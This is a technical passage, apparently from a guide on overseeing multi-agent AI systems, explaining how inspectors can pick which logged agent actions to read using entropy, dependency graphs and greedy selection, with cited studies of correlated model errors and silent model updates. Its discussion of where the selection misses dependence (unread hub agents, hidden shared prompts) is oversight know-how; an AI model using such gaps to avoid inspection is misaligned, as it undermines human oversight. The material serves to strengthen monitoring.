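In the cascade, a correct map of contacts can still miss a dependence between nodes. The infection starts from one node, and the data record only which nodes ended up infected. If the middle node was infected and one neighbour was not, the infection more likely came through the other neighbour. The two neighbours therefore remain dependent even when the middle node's state is known, because the data leave out the order of events. Agent logs usually have timestamps, and defining actions by when they happened can remove this kind of dependence.

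Even so, the pairwise method estimated entropy better and chose better nodes in these two models than treating every node as independent. Failing the path test means that the calculated entropies are approximate, but the selection can still be useful.

If i and j are also joined by an edge, forming a loop, the path test will be positive even though the graph is right. Inspectors should therefore apply the test only where removing the middle action would disconnect i from j.

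### Learning the graph from data

Inspectors can use an algorithm to propose the edges instead of starting from messages and files. *Greedy Learning of Markov Network Structure* (Netrapalli, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) gives an algorithm that finds each node's neighbours separately. For a given action, it starts with no neighbours and repeatedly adds whichever other action most reduces the given action's estimated entropy, conditional on the neighbours already chosen. It stops when the best reduction is less than a threshold, ε/2.

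On a tree, this gives the same result as Chow and Liu's 1968 method, which calculates the mutual information of every pair of nodes and picks the tree with the largest total. On a network with loops, the greedy version can add false edges even when it has the exact entropies. For example, a planner's decision may affect many workers, each of which affects a final integrator. The planner and integrator have no direct link, but with enough workers between them, the integrator predicts the planner better than any single worker does, so the algorithm joins them first. A pruning step can remove the false edge by checking whether the integrator still helps predict the planner once all the workers' actions are known, but this requires estimating joint entropies of many actions, which takes much more data.

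The algorithm can also miss real dependence. In the earlier example of two votes and an alarm, no single action helps predict another, so the algorithm leaves all three unconnected. Pairwise entropies also miss this dependence, giving 3 bits for the three actions although the true joint entropy is 2 bits.

Netrapalli and colleagues proved that their algorithm recovers the exact graph with high probability if every neighbour reduces the entropy by more than ε, influence fades with distance, loops are long, and the samples are independent. The required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but the other factors are large. For 200 yes-or-no actions with at most three neighbours each, an ε of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound in the proof exceeds 10¹⁵ rounds.

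In simulations the algorithm also worked on grids with many short loops, which the proof does not cover. The researchers then applied it to votes in the United States Senate in 2009 and 2010, where only about a tenth of the edges it found crossed party lines. This pattern is plausible, but nobody knows the true graph of influence among senators. Some of the edges within a party may reflect instructions that all its members received.

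For agents, the safest use of such an algorithm is probably to revise a graph drawn from the log. Edges that appear in both the log's graph and the algorithm's have support from the log and the data, while an edge that only the algorithm finds is a reason to look for a shared file, prompt or tool that the first graph omitted.

### How strongly AI agents' behaviour is correlated

Language models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers,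 and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Agreement alone can be misleading evidence of dependence, because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

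These studies compared models that answered questions separately. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents over 18,000 tasks, with one agent handing work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from another vendor did not weaken it significantly further.

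Agents built on different models can still make correlated errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among agents built on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. The agents often failed on the same question because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

None of these figures converts directly into bits of mutual information. If two agents fail together in 90 percent of the rounds in which either fails, they share 0.70 bits when each fails half the time, but only 0.07 bits when each fails once in a hundred rounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that several common measures of correlation can reverse the order of two conditions when failure rates differ. Inspectors therefore need to estimate mutual information from their own workflow.

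Experiments with shared inputs come closer to what a dependency graph represents. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in a task, with a target participation rate of one third. Giving all four agents the same random identifier left the average participation rate unchanged. But 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices. The models tended to treat the identifier as a number and take part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. Explicitly instructing the agents to choose independently reduced the effect but did not remove it.

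In another experiment, the same team separated the effect of shared inputs from that of overall preferences (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*). Each agent in a group of nine chose between two servers, A and B, without seeing the others' choices. Each prompt included a number with no stated purpose. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one, but the complete set of prompts was the same in both conditions.

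With GPT-6.1 Sol, server A received 160 of 216 requests when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when they did not, but the joint outcomes were very different. Among the 24 groups with a shared number, 17 sent every request to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. These counts imply that the choices of two agents in the same group had roughly 0.5 bits of mutual information, out of the 0.83 bits of entropy in each choice, even though the agents exchanged no messages.

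When the prompts contained no number, every GPT-6.1 Sol agent chose A. Their choices agreed perfectly but were not statistically dependent, because a choice that never varies has zero entropy. A shared base model makes actions dependent only when the agents also respond to something that varies and that the inspectors do not know.

### Interaction and hidden common causes

Two agents' actions can depend on each other because the agents interact, as when one reads the other's message, or because they share a hidden cause, as when both receive an unrecorded number. To tell these apart, researchers can give the agents the same inputs with communication off and then on. Dependence that remains with communication off comes from a common cause, and any increase with it on comes from interaction. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports such a comparison. Models from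 the same family often succeeded and failed together even when they worked alone, and passing answers along a chain or holding a debate often strengthened the correlation. The correlation was also stronger on tests of factual recall and truthfulness than on mathematics.

The two sources have different effects on the graph. Suppose a hidden prompt has two equally likely versions, and each agent independently has a 90 percent chance of taking the action favoured by the version in use. Any two agents' actions then share 0.320 bits of information. After an inspector reads a third agent's action, the first two still share 0.091 bits. One noisy action does not fully reveal the prompt, so no visible action can fully account for the link between two others.

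Every pair of agents therefore needs an edge. With 20 agents, the graph of visible actions has 190 edges, whereas a graph that includes the prompt has 20, one from the prompt to each agent. *Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation* (2017) states that, in general, removing a hidden variable from a graph connects all the nodes that depended on it to one another. The added edges break the sparsity assumption that most graph-learning methods make and that the pairwise method relies on for its speed and accuracy.

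The effect can be large. *Extremal graphical modeling with latent variables via convex optimization* (2024) describes a test in which a learning method that ignored hidden variables produced a graph with 252 edges, when the true graph had 30. With limited data, a learning algorithm can also find too few edges. Once an inspector knows the actions of many agents with the same prompt, the prompt is almost certain and the remaining links are too weak to detect. The algorithm may then keep an arbitrary few of the 190 edges, and a pairwise estimate built on them will overstate the joint entropy.

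The best remedy is to record the cause. A useful log includes the model version, the full prompt, any shared documents or identifiers, and any failures of shared tools. If the inspectors know before they start reading which prompt the agents received, they should estimate their tables from earlier rounds with that prompt. This removes most of the dependence that the prompt caused. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues assumed that agents with identical prompts chose independently, and used this to predict how many jobs each group would complete. Where choices varied at all, the predicted averages were off by a mean of only 0.056 jobs, although this does not test every feature of the joint distribution.

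If the inspectors don't know the cause in advance but can look it up, they can add it to the graph as a node and treat it as another entry to read. If the cause is a shared prompt, reading it may be more informative than reading the actions of several agents that received it.

Causes that nobody can record are harder to handle. *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010) presents a method that explains the data with a sparse graph plus a small number of hidden variables. The method assumes that all variables are jointly normal, which agents' actions are not. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016), a review, notes that many models of discrete data also contain hidden variables, but inspectors would need to adapt such a method to their own logs and test it. Even with more data, inspectors could not be sure which graph is right, because infinitely many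 graphs with hidden variables can produce the same pattern among the visible ones.

### When old logs stop being useful

All these estimates assume that the next round will resemble the earlier ones, and a change of model can break that assumption without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights and safety rules without changing the name customers use to reach it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

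The dependence between agents can change over time, as can their individual behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that adapt to feedback from an evaluator, GPT-4o. In May 2026, a measure of coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure with the same dated version of the model gave zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent update to the model was the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, but a dependency graph estimated in May would have been wrong in June.

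A new prompt can have the same effect immediately. After 30 rounds of the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with a plain report of travel times. About 4 percent of agents chose the road that had been less crowded the day before when they were given the warning, but between 96 and 100 percent did in the first round after the change.

Inspectors should therefore store the model version and prompt with every round and start new tables when either changes. They should also check for drift in the agents' behavior that occurs without a version change. New tables contain few rounds at first, so the bias of small samples returns. Merging five values into two categories reduces this bias. After 100 rounds, it lowers the false dependence estimated between independent actions from 0.12 bits to 0.007. Inspectors can use coarse categories just after an update and restore the finer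 ones as the log grows. They can also pool the tables of agents with the same model, prompt and role if those agents behave alike in the new rounds.

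## Running the greedy selection step by step

Once inspectors have an aim, a dependency graph and tables of past behaviour, they can use greedy selection to choose which actions to read, one at a time. If A is the set chosen so far, they next choose the action i with the largest H(i | A), the uncertainty that would remain about i after they had read everything in A.

Because H(A ∪ {i}) = H(A) + H(i | A), the action with the highest conditional entropy H(i | A) also raises the joint entropy most. A is empty at the start, so the first action selected is the one that is most uncertain on its own. After that, an action scores low if the selected ones already predict it, however uncertain it was at the start. In the earlier example of ten teams of 20, where all members of a team make the same choice, selecting one member's action reduces the scores of the other 19 to zero. Each new selection therefore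 comes from a different team, and after ten selections no uncertainty remains.

Inspectors may have to read some entries, such as every change to a payment system. They can put these in A before the first step. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, note that fixing part of a set in advance preserves diminishing returns among the remaining items, so the greedy rule still applies to them.

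Choosing 20 actions from 200 this way requires computing only 3,810 conditional entropies, but each one can take a very large amount of computation. If every action has K possible values, the calculation at step t sums over about K^t combinations. Radicchi and Castellano conclude that the direct calculation is usable only for very small sets.

The simplest shortcut treats all actions as independent and ranks them by their own entropies. This is fast, but it ignores the dependence between actions, so it fails in the ten-team example.

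### Building the entropy from pairs

Radicchi and Castellano keep the dependence between actions but calculate it from pairs. They begin with Bayes' rule, written in terms of entropies:

H(i | A) = H(i) + H(A | i) − H(A).

The first term comes from the table for action i, and the last is the running total from the previous step. Only H(A | i), the uncertainty about the chosen actions if i were known, needs a new calculation.

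Suppose the dependency graph is a tree, so that exactly one path joins any two actions. From each chosen action j, follow the path towards i and stop at the first chosen action on the way, or at i itself if there is none. Call the stopping point s(j). The estimate is

H_pair(A | i) = Σ H(j | s(j)),

with one term for each chosen action.

For example, suppose the chosen set contains a reviewer's verdict, two test results and a deployment decision, and the candidate is the original patch. In the dependency tree, the verdict lies between the patch and both tests, and the second test lies between the verdict and the deployment. The sum is

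H(verdict | patch) + H(test 1 | verdict) + H(test 2 | verdict) + H(deployment | test 2).

This works because, once the verdict is known, the patch gives no further information about the tests, and neither test gives any further information about the other. Radicchi and Castellano derive their formula from a tree of this shape.

Each term involves only two actions, so with five values per action the largest table has 25 cells. The pairwise total for a set is never lower than its true joint entropy, because the exact calculation conditions each action on all those counted before it, while the pairwise method conditions it on just one, and removing conditions cannot lower entropy. The total also never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, because conditioning one action on another cannot raise its entropy.

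### A chain of five agents

Suppose five agents pass work along a line. Each is equally likely to choose yes or no, and neighbours disagree 10 percent of the time, independently at each link. Two agents d links apart disagree when an odd number of those links produce a disagreement, which happens with probability (1 − 0.8^d)/2.

| Distance between agents | Probability of disagreement | Entropy of one action given the other (bits) |
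|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.875 |

The five actions in the chain have a joint entropy of 1 + 4 × 0.469 = 2.876 bits. Each action has 1 bit on its own, so all five tie at the first step. If the selection starts with agent 1, it picks agent 5 next, because agent 5's action is the hardest to predict from agent 1's. Those two actions have a joint entropy of 1.875 bits, leaving 1.00 bit in the other three.

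At the third step, the pairwise formula gives agent 3 a score of

H(3) + H(1 | 3) + H(5 | 3) − H(1, 5) = 1 + 0.680 + 0.680 − 1.875 = 0.485 bits.

Agents 2 and 4 each score 0.395, so the rule chooses the middle agent.

The outcome for two readings depends on how the tie is broken. A run that starts in the middle can add only an agent two links away, which brings the total to 1.680 bits. Greedy selection never removes an action, so it cannot then switch to the two ends. Running the selection once from each tied action and keeping the set with the largest joint entropy fixes this, and it takes little computation here.

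| Agents read | Joint entropy (bits) | Residual entropy (bits) | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1.875 | 1.001 | 0.38 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.802 | 1.074 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.680 | 1.196 | 0.38 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.680 | 1.196 | 0.30 |

Reading agents 2 and 4 leaves more entropy than reading the two ends, but it gives fewer expected wrong guesses because every unread agent is next to one that people have read. Each unread action is guessed wrongly 10 percent of the time. When people read the two ends instead, agent 3 is two links from the nearest agent they have read, and its action is guessed wrongly 18 percent of the time.

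Agents 2 and 5 have higher joint entropy than agents 2 and 4, and inspecting either pair leaves the same expected number of wrong guesses. Greedy selection picks 2 and 5 when it starts with agent 2. Compared with the two end agents, this pair has 0.07 bits less joint entropy but leads to about a fifth fewer wrong guesses. When several starting points give nearly the same joint entropy, inspectors should therefore also compare the resulting sets on expected wrong guesses.

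For a chain, inspectors can compute the best set instead of selecting greedily. Krause and Guestrin showed that reading one action splits a chain into two stretches that give no further information about each other. Their dynamic programming algorithm solves the short stretches first, then combines the answers to solve longer ones. For a chain of n actions, it needs about n³/6 evaluations per unit of budget, or roughly 27 million for 20 readings from a chain of 200 actions. It also works when some actions use more of the budget than others, provided the amounts are whole numbers.

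### Branches that nobody has read

Radicchi and Castellano state that their pairwise entropy is exact for an equilibrium system on a tree if the system satisfies detailed balance, meaning that each change of state happens as often as its reverse. The values are exact for the five-agent chain, but these conditions are not sufficient, because the values are inexact for a simple star that meets them.

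Suppose a planner is equally likely to choose yes or no, and three workers each disagree with it 5 percent of the time, independently of one another. The graph is a tree with the planner at its hub. These probabilities match a small Ising model, the model of magnetism that Radicchi and Castellano use as an example that satisfies their conditions. The inspectors choose the three workers and do not inspect the planner.

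Two workers disagree with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so each has 0.453 bits of entropy given the other. The pairwise total is 1 + 0.453 + 0.453 = 1.906 bits. Of the eight possible combinations of the workers' choices, the two unanimous ones have probability 0.42875 each and the other six have 0.02375 each, so the true joint entropy is 1.817 bits.

The error arises when the third worker is the candidate. The paths from the first two workers to the third pass only through the unread planner, so the sum treats the first two as independent once the third is known. They remain dependent, because each gives information about the planner. In the earlier example with the patch and the verdict, the paths branched instead at the verdict, which was in the chosen set.

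The formula is exact on a tree under a stricter condition. In the smallest subtree that connects the chosen actions, any action where three or more branches meet must also be chosen. For a candidate's score to be exact, this should hold both before and after adding the candidate. A chain has no branching points, so it always meets the condition.

The error grows with the number of workers. With 20 workers, the pairwise method gives 1 + 19 × 0.453 = 9.6 bits, but the true entropy cannot exceed that of the planner and workers together, which is 1 + 20 × 0.286 = 6.73 bits.

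Greedy selection tends to run into this problem because it avoids hubs. Choosing one worker leaves the planner with only 0.286 bits of entropy and every other worker with 0.453, so greedy selection keeps choosing workers.

Errors of this size can change the selection. Suppose the log also contains an unrelated action with 0.4 bits of entropy. After two workers have been chosen, a third actually adds 0.364 bits, so an exact greedy rule would choose the unrelated action next. The pairwise method estimates 0.453 bits for every further worker, so it would choose all 20 workers before the unrelated action.

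The method can also produce negative scores, which are impossible for a conditional entropy. If three workers are in the set and the planner is the candidate, the formula gives 1 + 3 × 0.286 − 1.906 = −0.047 bits, although the true conditional entropy is 0.043 bits. Each pairwise total is an upper bound, but a score is the difference between two totals, so it can be too high or too low. A negative score is a warning that the chosen set surrounds an unread branching point.

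### Graphs with loops

If the graph has loops, several paths may join two actions, so "the path" between them is ambiguous. Radicchi and Castellano resolve this by drawing a spanning tree, which keeps just enough edges to connect all the actions without loops. They draw a new tree for each candidate, with the candidate at its root.

A variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, chooses the tree. It starts at the candidate and repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited action. Passing through an unread action adds no distance. Reaching a chosen action adds its entropy given the previous chosen action on the route, or given the candidate if there is none. If the algorithm finds a shorter route to an action, it replaces the old one.

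The total for a set is an upper bound on its entropy whichever tree the method uses. The Dijkstra-like search is meant to keep that bound low, but it does not always find the lowest one, because it minimizes each action's distance from the candidate, whereas the formula adds up the individual terms.

Three actions in a triangle show the difference. Each has two equally likely outcomes, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The inspectors have already chosen two actions that almost always agree. Knowing one of these leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the other, while knowing the candidate leaves 0.5 bits about each. The direct route from the candidate to each chosen action has length 0.5, and the route through the other chosen action has length 0.6, so the algorithm keeps the two direct routes, whose lengths add up to 1 bit. The candidate's score is then 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9 bits, even though knowing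 either chosen action alone would reduce the uncertainty about the candidate to 0.5 bits.

A different tree fixes this case by attaching each chosen action to the action already in the tree that best predicts it, as Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees does. The terms are then 0.5 and 0.1, and the candidate's score falls to 0.5 bits. When agents that act alike also share a neighbour, as two copies of a tester working for the same planner would, inspectors should use whichever tree gives the lower total.

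No tree can recover dependence that appears only among three or more actions together, as in the earlier example of two votes and an alarm.

### Avoiding needless recalculation

Radicchi and Castellano estimate that the work of ranking all N actions grows as N³. Scoring one candidate requires visiting the tree's roughly N edges, each step scores up to N candidates, and a full ranking takes N steps. Ranking 200 actions takes about 8 million edge visits, which a computer can do quickly. Ranking 10,000 actions takes about a trillion.

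Lazy evaluation avoids recalculating most of the scores at each step. Adding an action to the chosen set cannot raise the conditional entropy of the others, so a candidate's old score is an upper limit on its current one. The algorithm keeps the candidates in order of their last known scores and recalculates only the top one. If that candidate stays on top with its new score, no other can beat it, and the algorithm chooses it. Otherwise, the candidate moves down the list and the algorithm recalculates the score of the new top candidate.

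In the five-agent chain, after the rule chooses agent 1, the others score 0.875, 0.802, 0.680 and 0.469 bits, from agent 5 down to agent 2. The rule chooses agent 5, which leaves agent 4 at the top of the list. Agent 4's new score is only 0.395, so agent 3 moves to the top with its old score of 0.680. Agent 3's new score is 0.485, which is still higher than agent 2's old score of 0.469, so the algorithm chooses agent 3 without recalculating agent 2's score.

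The saving increases with the number of actions, N. In timing tests on simulated networks, Radicchi and Castellano found that the number of recalculations per step grew only with the logarithm of N, so total running time grew roughly as N² log N. They fitted this curve to measurements from one model of spreading on one type of network, and the worst-case running time still grows as N³. The timings also exclude computing the single and pairwise entropies. Inspectors can reduce that work too, by computing each pair's entropy only when the algorithm first needs it.

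Lazy evaluation treats old scores as upper limits, which is safe for exact conditional entropies because they cannot rise as the set grows. Pairwise scores can. Suppose nobody reads the planner's action, one careful worker disagrees with the planner 5 percent of the time, and several erratic workers each disagree with it 20 percent of the time. With only the careful worker in the set, each erratic worker scores 0.778 bits. Adding one erratic worker raises the pairwise score of the next to 0.904 bits, even though its true conditional entropy has not risen. Lazy evaluation may therefore choose a different action from a full recalculation. With 200 actions, it is practical to recalculate every score and avoid the problem.

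### Sampling the chosen actions instead

Krause and Guestrin gave another way to calculate conditional entropies in 2005, and it handles unread hubs correctly. It needs a full probability model of the graph, including any unread actions, but it does not sum over every combination of values. To estimate H(i | A), a computer repeats three operations:

1. Draw a set of values for the actions in A from the model.
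2. Calculate the probability of each value of i, given the values drawn.
3. Calculate the entropy of those probabilities.

The average of the entropies is the estimate. The second operation is called inference, and it takes account of all the chosen actions together.

With the planner and three workers, suppose the first two workers are in A and the third is the candidate. In 90.5 percent of draws the first two agree. The planner then almost certainly made the same choice, and the third worker has 0.297 bits of entropy. In the other 9.5 percent they disagree, which leaves the planner's choice an even bet and the third worker with 1 bit. The average is

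0.905 × 0.297 + 0.095 × 1 = 0.364 bits,

which is the true value, whereas the pairwise method gives 0.453. A computer drawing samples would get close to 0.364, with an error that shrinks as it draws more. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy in one conditional entropy does not depend on how many actions are already in A.

The running time depends on inference. On a tree, two sweeps through the graph update the probabilities of every unread action, so each set of sampled values can be used to evaluate all the candidates at that step. With 1,000 samples per step, choosing 20 actions takes 20,000 pairs of sweeps, which is practical for a tree of 200 actions. Krause and Guestrin note that inference is also efficient on graphs with bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. In a densely connected graph, inference can be as hard as the original problem.

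Inspectors could enumerate the values of the chosen actions instead of sampling them. Mishra, Adiga and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Optimal Surveillance for Epidemic Prevalence in Networks*, did this for the related task of choosing which people to test to learn the size of an outbreak. To score a set of k people, their exact method for trees runs a message-passing calculation for up to 2^k combinations of test results. That is at most 1,024 runs for 10 people but about a million for 20, and a greedy rule has to score thousands of sets.

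For general networks, Mishra and colleagues simulated 30,000 outbreaks for each scenario and estimated the entropies by counting outcomes. Counting suits their problem because the target is a single number and they tested at most 10 people. The joint entropy of 20 agents' actions can exceed 14.9 bits, the highest estimate that counting 30,000 outcomes can give. Sampling with inference avoids this limit because it calculates each step's contribution from the model's probabilities and adds them up.

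The pairwise method needs only tables for single actions and pairs of actions, which inspectors can estimate directly from the log, but it is inaccurate around unread branching points. Sampling with inference treats those points correctly if the model is right, but any error in the model, including a missing common cause, affects its results. A reasonable procedure is to select with the pairwise method, recalculate the joint entropy of the final set by sampling, and repeat the selection with sampled entropies if the two totals differ by more than the gap in score between the last chosen action and the next candidate.

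People who can choose each entry after reading the last one can enter the actual values into the model instead of sampling, run inference once, and open the entry with the largest remaining entropy. In the planner example, the third worker's entry has a full bit of entropy if the first two workers disagreed, but only 0.297 bits if they agreed, in which case other entries probably deserve attention first.

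### Entries that take different times to read

So far every entry has counted equally against the budget. In practice, one entry may be a single tool call and another a transcript that takes half an hour to read. If c(i) is the time needed to read action i, the natural change is to choose the action with the largest gain per minute,

H(i | A) / c(i),

among those that still fit in the remaining time.

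In the five-agent chain, suppose agent 5's entry takes 15 minutes to inspect, the others take 5 minutes each, and people have 20 minutes in total. Gain per minute favours the four short entries, which together account for 2.407 bits. The entries at the two ends of the chain also take 20 minutes but account for only 1.875 bits.

But this rule can also fail badly. Stanford's course notes *Outbreak Detection in Networks* give an example with two sensors, one cheap and slightly useful, the other very useful but expensive enough to need the whole budget. In a log, suppose people have 60 minutes, a status message takes 1 minute and has 0.1 bits, and an independent transcript takes 60 minutes and has 4 bits. The message gives 0.1 bits per minute and the transcript 0.067, so people following the rule inspect the message first. The transcript no longer fits in the remaining 59 minutes, and they finish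 with 0.1 bits instead of 4.

The standard remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single entry that fits in the budget and read whichever has more entropy. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944* that this always achieves at least about 42.944 percent of the best possible value, and that no higher percentage holds in every case. Earlier work had placed the figure between 42.7 and 42.945 percent.

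Their worst case could plausibly arise in an inspection. The best selection includes two long entries, each taking about 46 percent of the available time. The log also contains many short entries, each of which repeats a small part of the long ones but gives slightly more information per minute. The greedy rule selects short entries until neither long one fits in the remaining time. In an hour of inspection, the long entries might be two 27-minute transcripts, and the short ones might be status messages that partly summarize them.

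Baliga and colleagues also draw practical conclusions from the proof:

- When the entry with the best rate does not fit, skip it and continue down the list. A version that stops there guarantees only 35.8 percent.
- Divide the gain by the cost itself. Dividing by the square root of the cost, or by any power other than one, removes the guarantee entirely.
- If the worst case matters, take every partial list that the greedy rule produces, add the best single entry that fits, and keep the best result. This raises the guarantee to 50 percent.

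CELF runs the greedy rule twice, once using gain per minute and once using gain alone, and keeps the better set. The Stanford notes give its guarantee as ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32 percent. Baliga and colleagues proved that the exact figure is again 42.9 percent, provided both runs skip entries that do not fit.

Inspectors can recover the full 63 percent guarantee with much more computation. Krause and Guestrin describe a method that starts from every set of three actions within the budget, fills out each set by adding the actions with the highest gain per unit cost, and keeps the best result. With 200 actions there are about 1.3 million starting sets, and the number of conditional entropies to compute grows as the fifth power of the number of actions. The method is feasible for a few dozen actions but rarely for a few hundred.

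Most inspection teams will not need the more complex method. The simpler method reaches its worst case only when it misses an entry that takes at least about 44 percent of the available time. If no entry takes more than a fraction δ of that time, choosing by gain per minute alone achieves at least 1 − e^−(1−δ) of the best value. With an hour available and no entry longer than three minutes, that is 61 percent. Inspectors can often keep entries short enough by splitting a long transcript into separate decisions, each with its own values and place in the dependency graph.

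All these results assume that reading times add up. They may not, because someone who has just read one of an agent's decisions already knows the context and can read the next one faster. A simple correction is to group decisions that people would naturally read together and treat each group as one entry, using its joint entropy as the gain and the time to read the whole group as its reading time.

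## When the near-optimality guarantee holds and what it promises

Greedy selection never undoes a choice, and on the five-agent chain a run that started in the middle ended with less joint entropy than the best pair. A theorem from 1978 limits this shortfall. If all entries take equally long to read, the k actions that greedy selection chooses have at least 63 percent of the joint entropy of the best k actions, whatever the shape of the dependency graph. The theorem applies because joint entropy is monotone and submodular, and both properties have short proofs.

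### Why joint entropy has diminishing returns

Adding action i to a set A raises the joint entropy by H(i | A). This is an average of entropies, none of which can be negative when the action has finitely many values. The joint entropy is therefore monotone, meaning that it never falls when the set grows.

Joint entropy is submodular if H(i | B) is no larger than H(i | A) whenever the set B contains A but not i. Someone who has read A assigns certain probabilities to the values of i. Reading the rest of B changes these to one of several possible sets of probabilities, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original set. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so a mixture has at least as much entropy as its parts have on average. For example, a certain yes and a certain no each have zero entropy, but an equal mixture of the two has 1 bit. The average uncertainty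 about i after reading B therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty after reading only A. Krause and Guestrin derive the submodularity of joint entropy from this "information never hurts" principle.

### The argument for 63 percent

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the theorem for every monotone submodular function that is zero on the empty set. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization* (Satsangi, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2016) gives a short version of the proof. Let S be the best set of k actions, and let A be the set that greedy selection has built so far.

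1. Joint entropy is monotone, so S and A together have at least as much of it as S alone: H(S) ≤ H(S ∪ A).
2. Now add the members of S to A one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would add directly to A, so H(S ∪ A) ≤ H(A) + Σ H(i | A), where the sum runs over the members of S.
3. The sum therefore covers the whole shortfall, H(S) − H(A). It has at most k terms, so at least one action adds 1/k of the shortfall or more. Greedy selection takes the action that adds the most, so its next step also recovers at least 1/k of the shortfall.

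The shortfall starts at H(S), and each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it. After k steps,

H(A) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × H(S).

The guaranteed share is 75 percent for two readings and 64.2 percent for 20. It falls toward 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 percent, as the number of readings k grows.

The joint entropy of a greedy selection can be as low as this bound. Suppose a log contains eight independent facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. One entry records facts 1 to 4, another records facts 5 to 8, and a summary records facts 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each entry has 4 bits of entropy. If greedy selection breaks the tie by choosing the summary, either of the other entries adds only 2 bits, for a total of 6. The two detailed entries together have 8 bits, so greedy selection gets 75 percent of the maximum. Trying every tied entry as a starting point would find the better pair, unless the summary also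 recorded a small extra detail that broke the tie in its favour.

The same argument works when the greedy set and the set it is compared with differ in size. Golovin and Krause (2010) show in *Adaptive Submodularity* that ℓ greedy choices achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the value of the best k. Forty greedy readings therefore have at least 86 percent of the joint entropy of the best 20, and 60 have at least 95 percent. If inspectors run out of time after 12 entries on a greedy list, the original guarantee still holds for those entries relative to the best 12.

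The theorem gives this assurance under four conditions:

- Every action has finitely many values.
- The joint probabilities are correct.
- The computed gains, H(i | A), are accurate.
- The budget is a fixed number of entries that cost the same to read.

The condition on the joint probabilities is the easiest to overlook, because a program can compute every entropy exactly from a wrong model. In the example with ten teams of 20 agents, all members of a team make the same choice. A model that treats the 200 actions as independent assigns each of them 1 bit at every step, so greedy selection may fill its budget of 20 with a single team. Under this model, the set has 20 bits of entropy, the most any set of 20 can have. Its true entropy is 1 bit, and selecting two members from each team would give 10 bits.

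### A good share of the entropy can leave a large residual

The guarantee concerns the joint entropy of the inspected actions, but the inspectors want to know how much uncertainty remains in the others. Suppose the whole log has 100 bits of entropy and the best set has 90. Greedy selection is guaranteed only 0.632 × 90 = 56.9 bits, so it may leave 43.1 bits unresolved when the best set would leave 10.

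In general, greedy selection can leave up to H(S)/e more bits of uncertainty than the best set S, or about 37 percent of that set's joint entropy. If a few entries would explain a log completely, the best set leaves zero uncertainty, so no multiple of that amount can serve as a limit for greedy selection, which may still leave about 37 percent of the total uncertainty.

A high share of the best value can also mean little. If all 200 actions are independent yes-or-no choices with equal odds, greedy selection reaches 100 percent of the best value, but so does random selection, and 180 bits of uncertainty remain after 20 inspections either way. When actions are nearly independent and about equally uncertain, a random set also exceeds 63 percent of the best value, so the theorem is no reason to prefer greedy selection.

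### How dependence changes the guarantee

Curvature measures how far an objective is from this independent case. For joint entropy, the total curvature is

c = 1 − min H(i | all other actions) / H(i),

where the minimum is over all actions with some uncertainty. It is zero when the actions are independent, and one when the other actions fully determine at least one of them. Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that greedy selection achieves at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best value. That is 95 percent for a curvature of 0.1, 79 percent for 0.5 and the familiar 63 percent for 1.

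Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, give a sharper version for a known budget:

(1/c) × [1 − (1 − c/k)^k].

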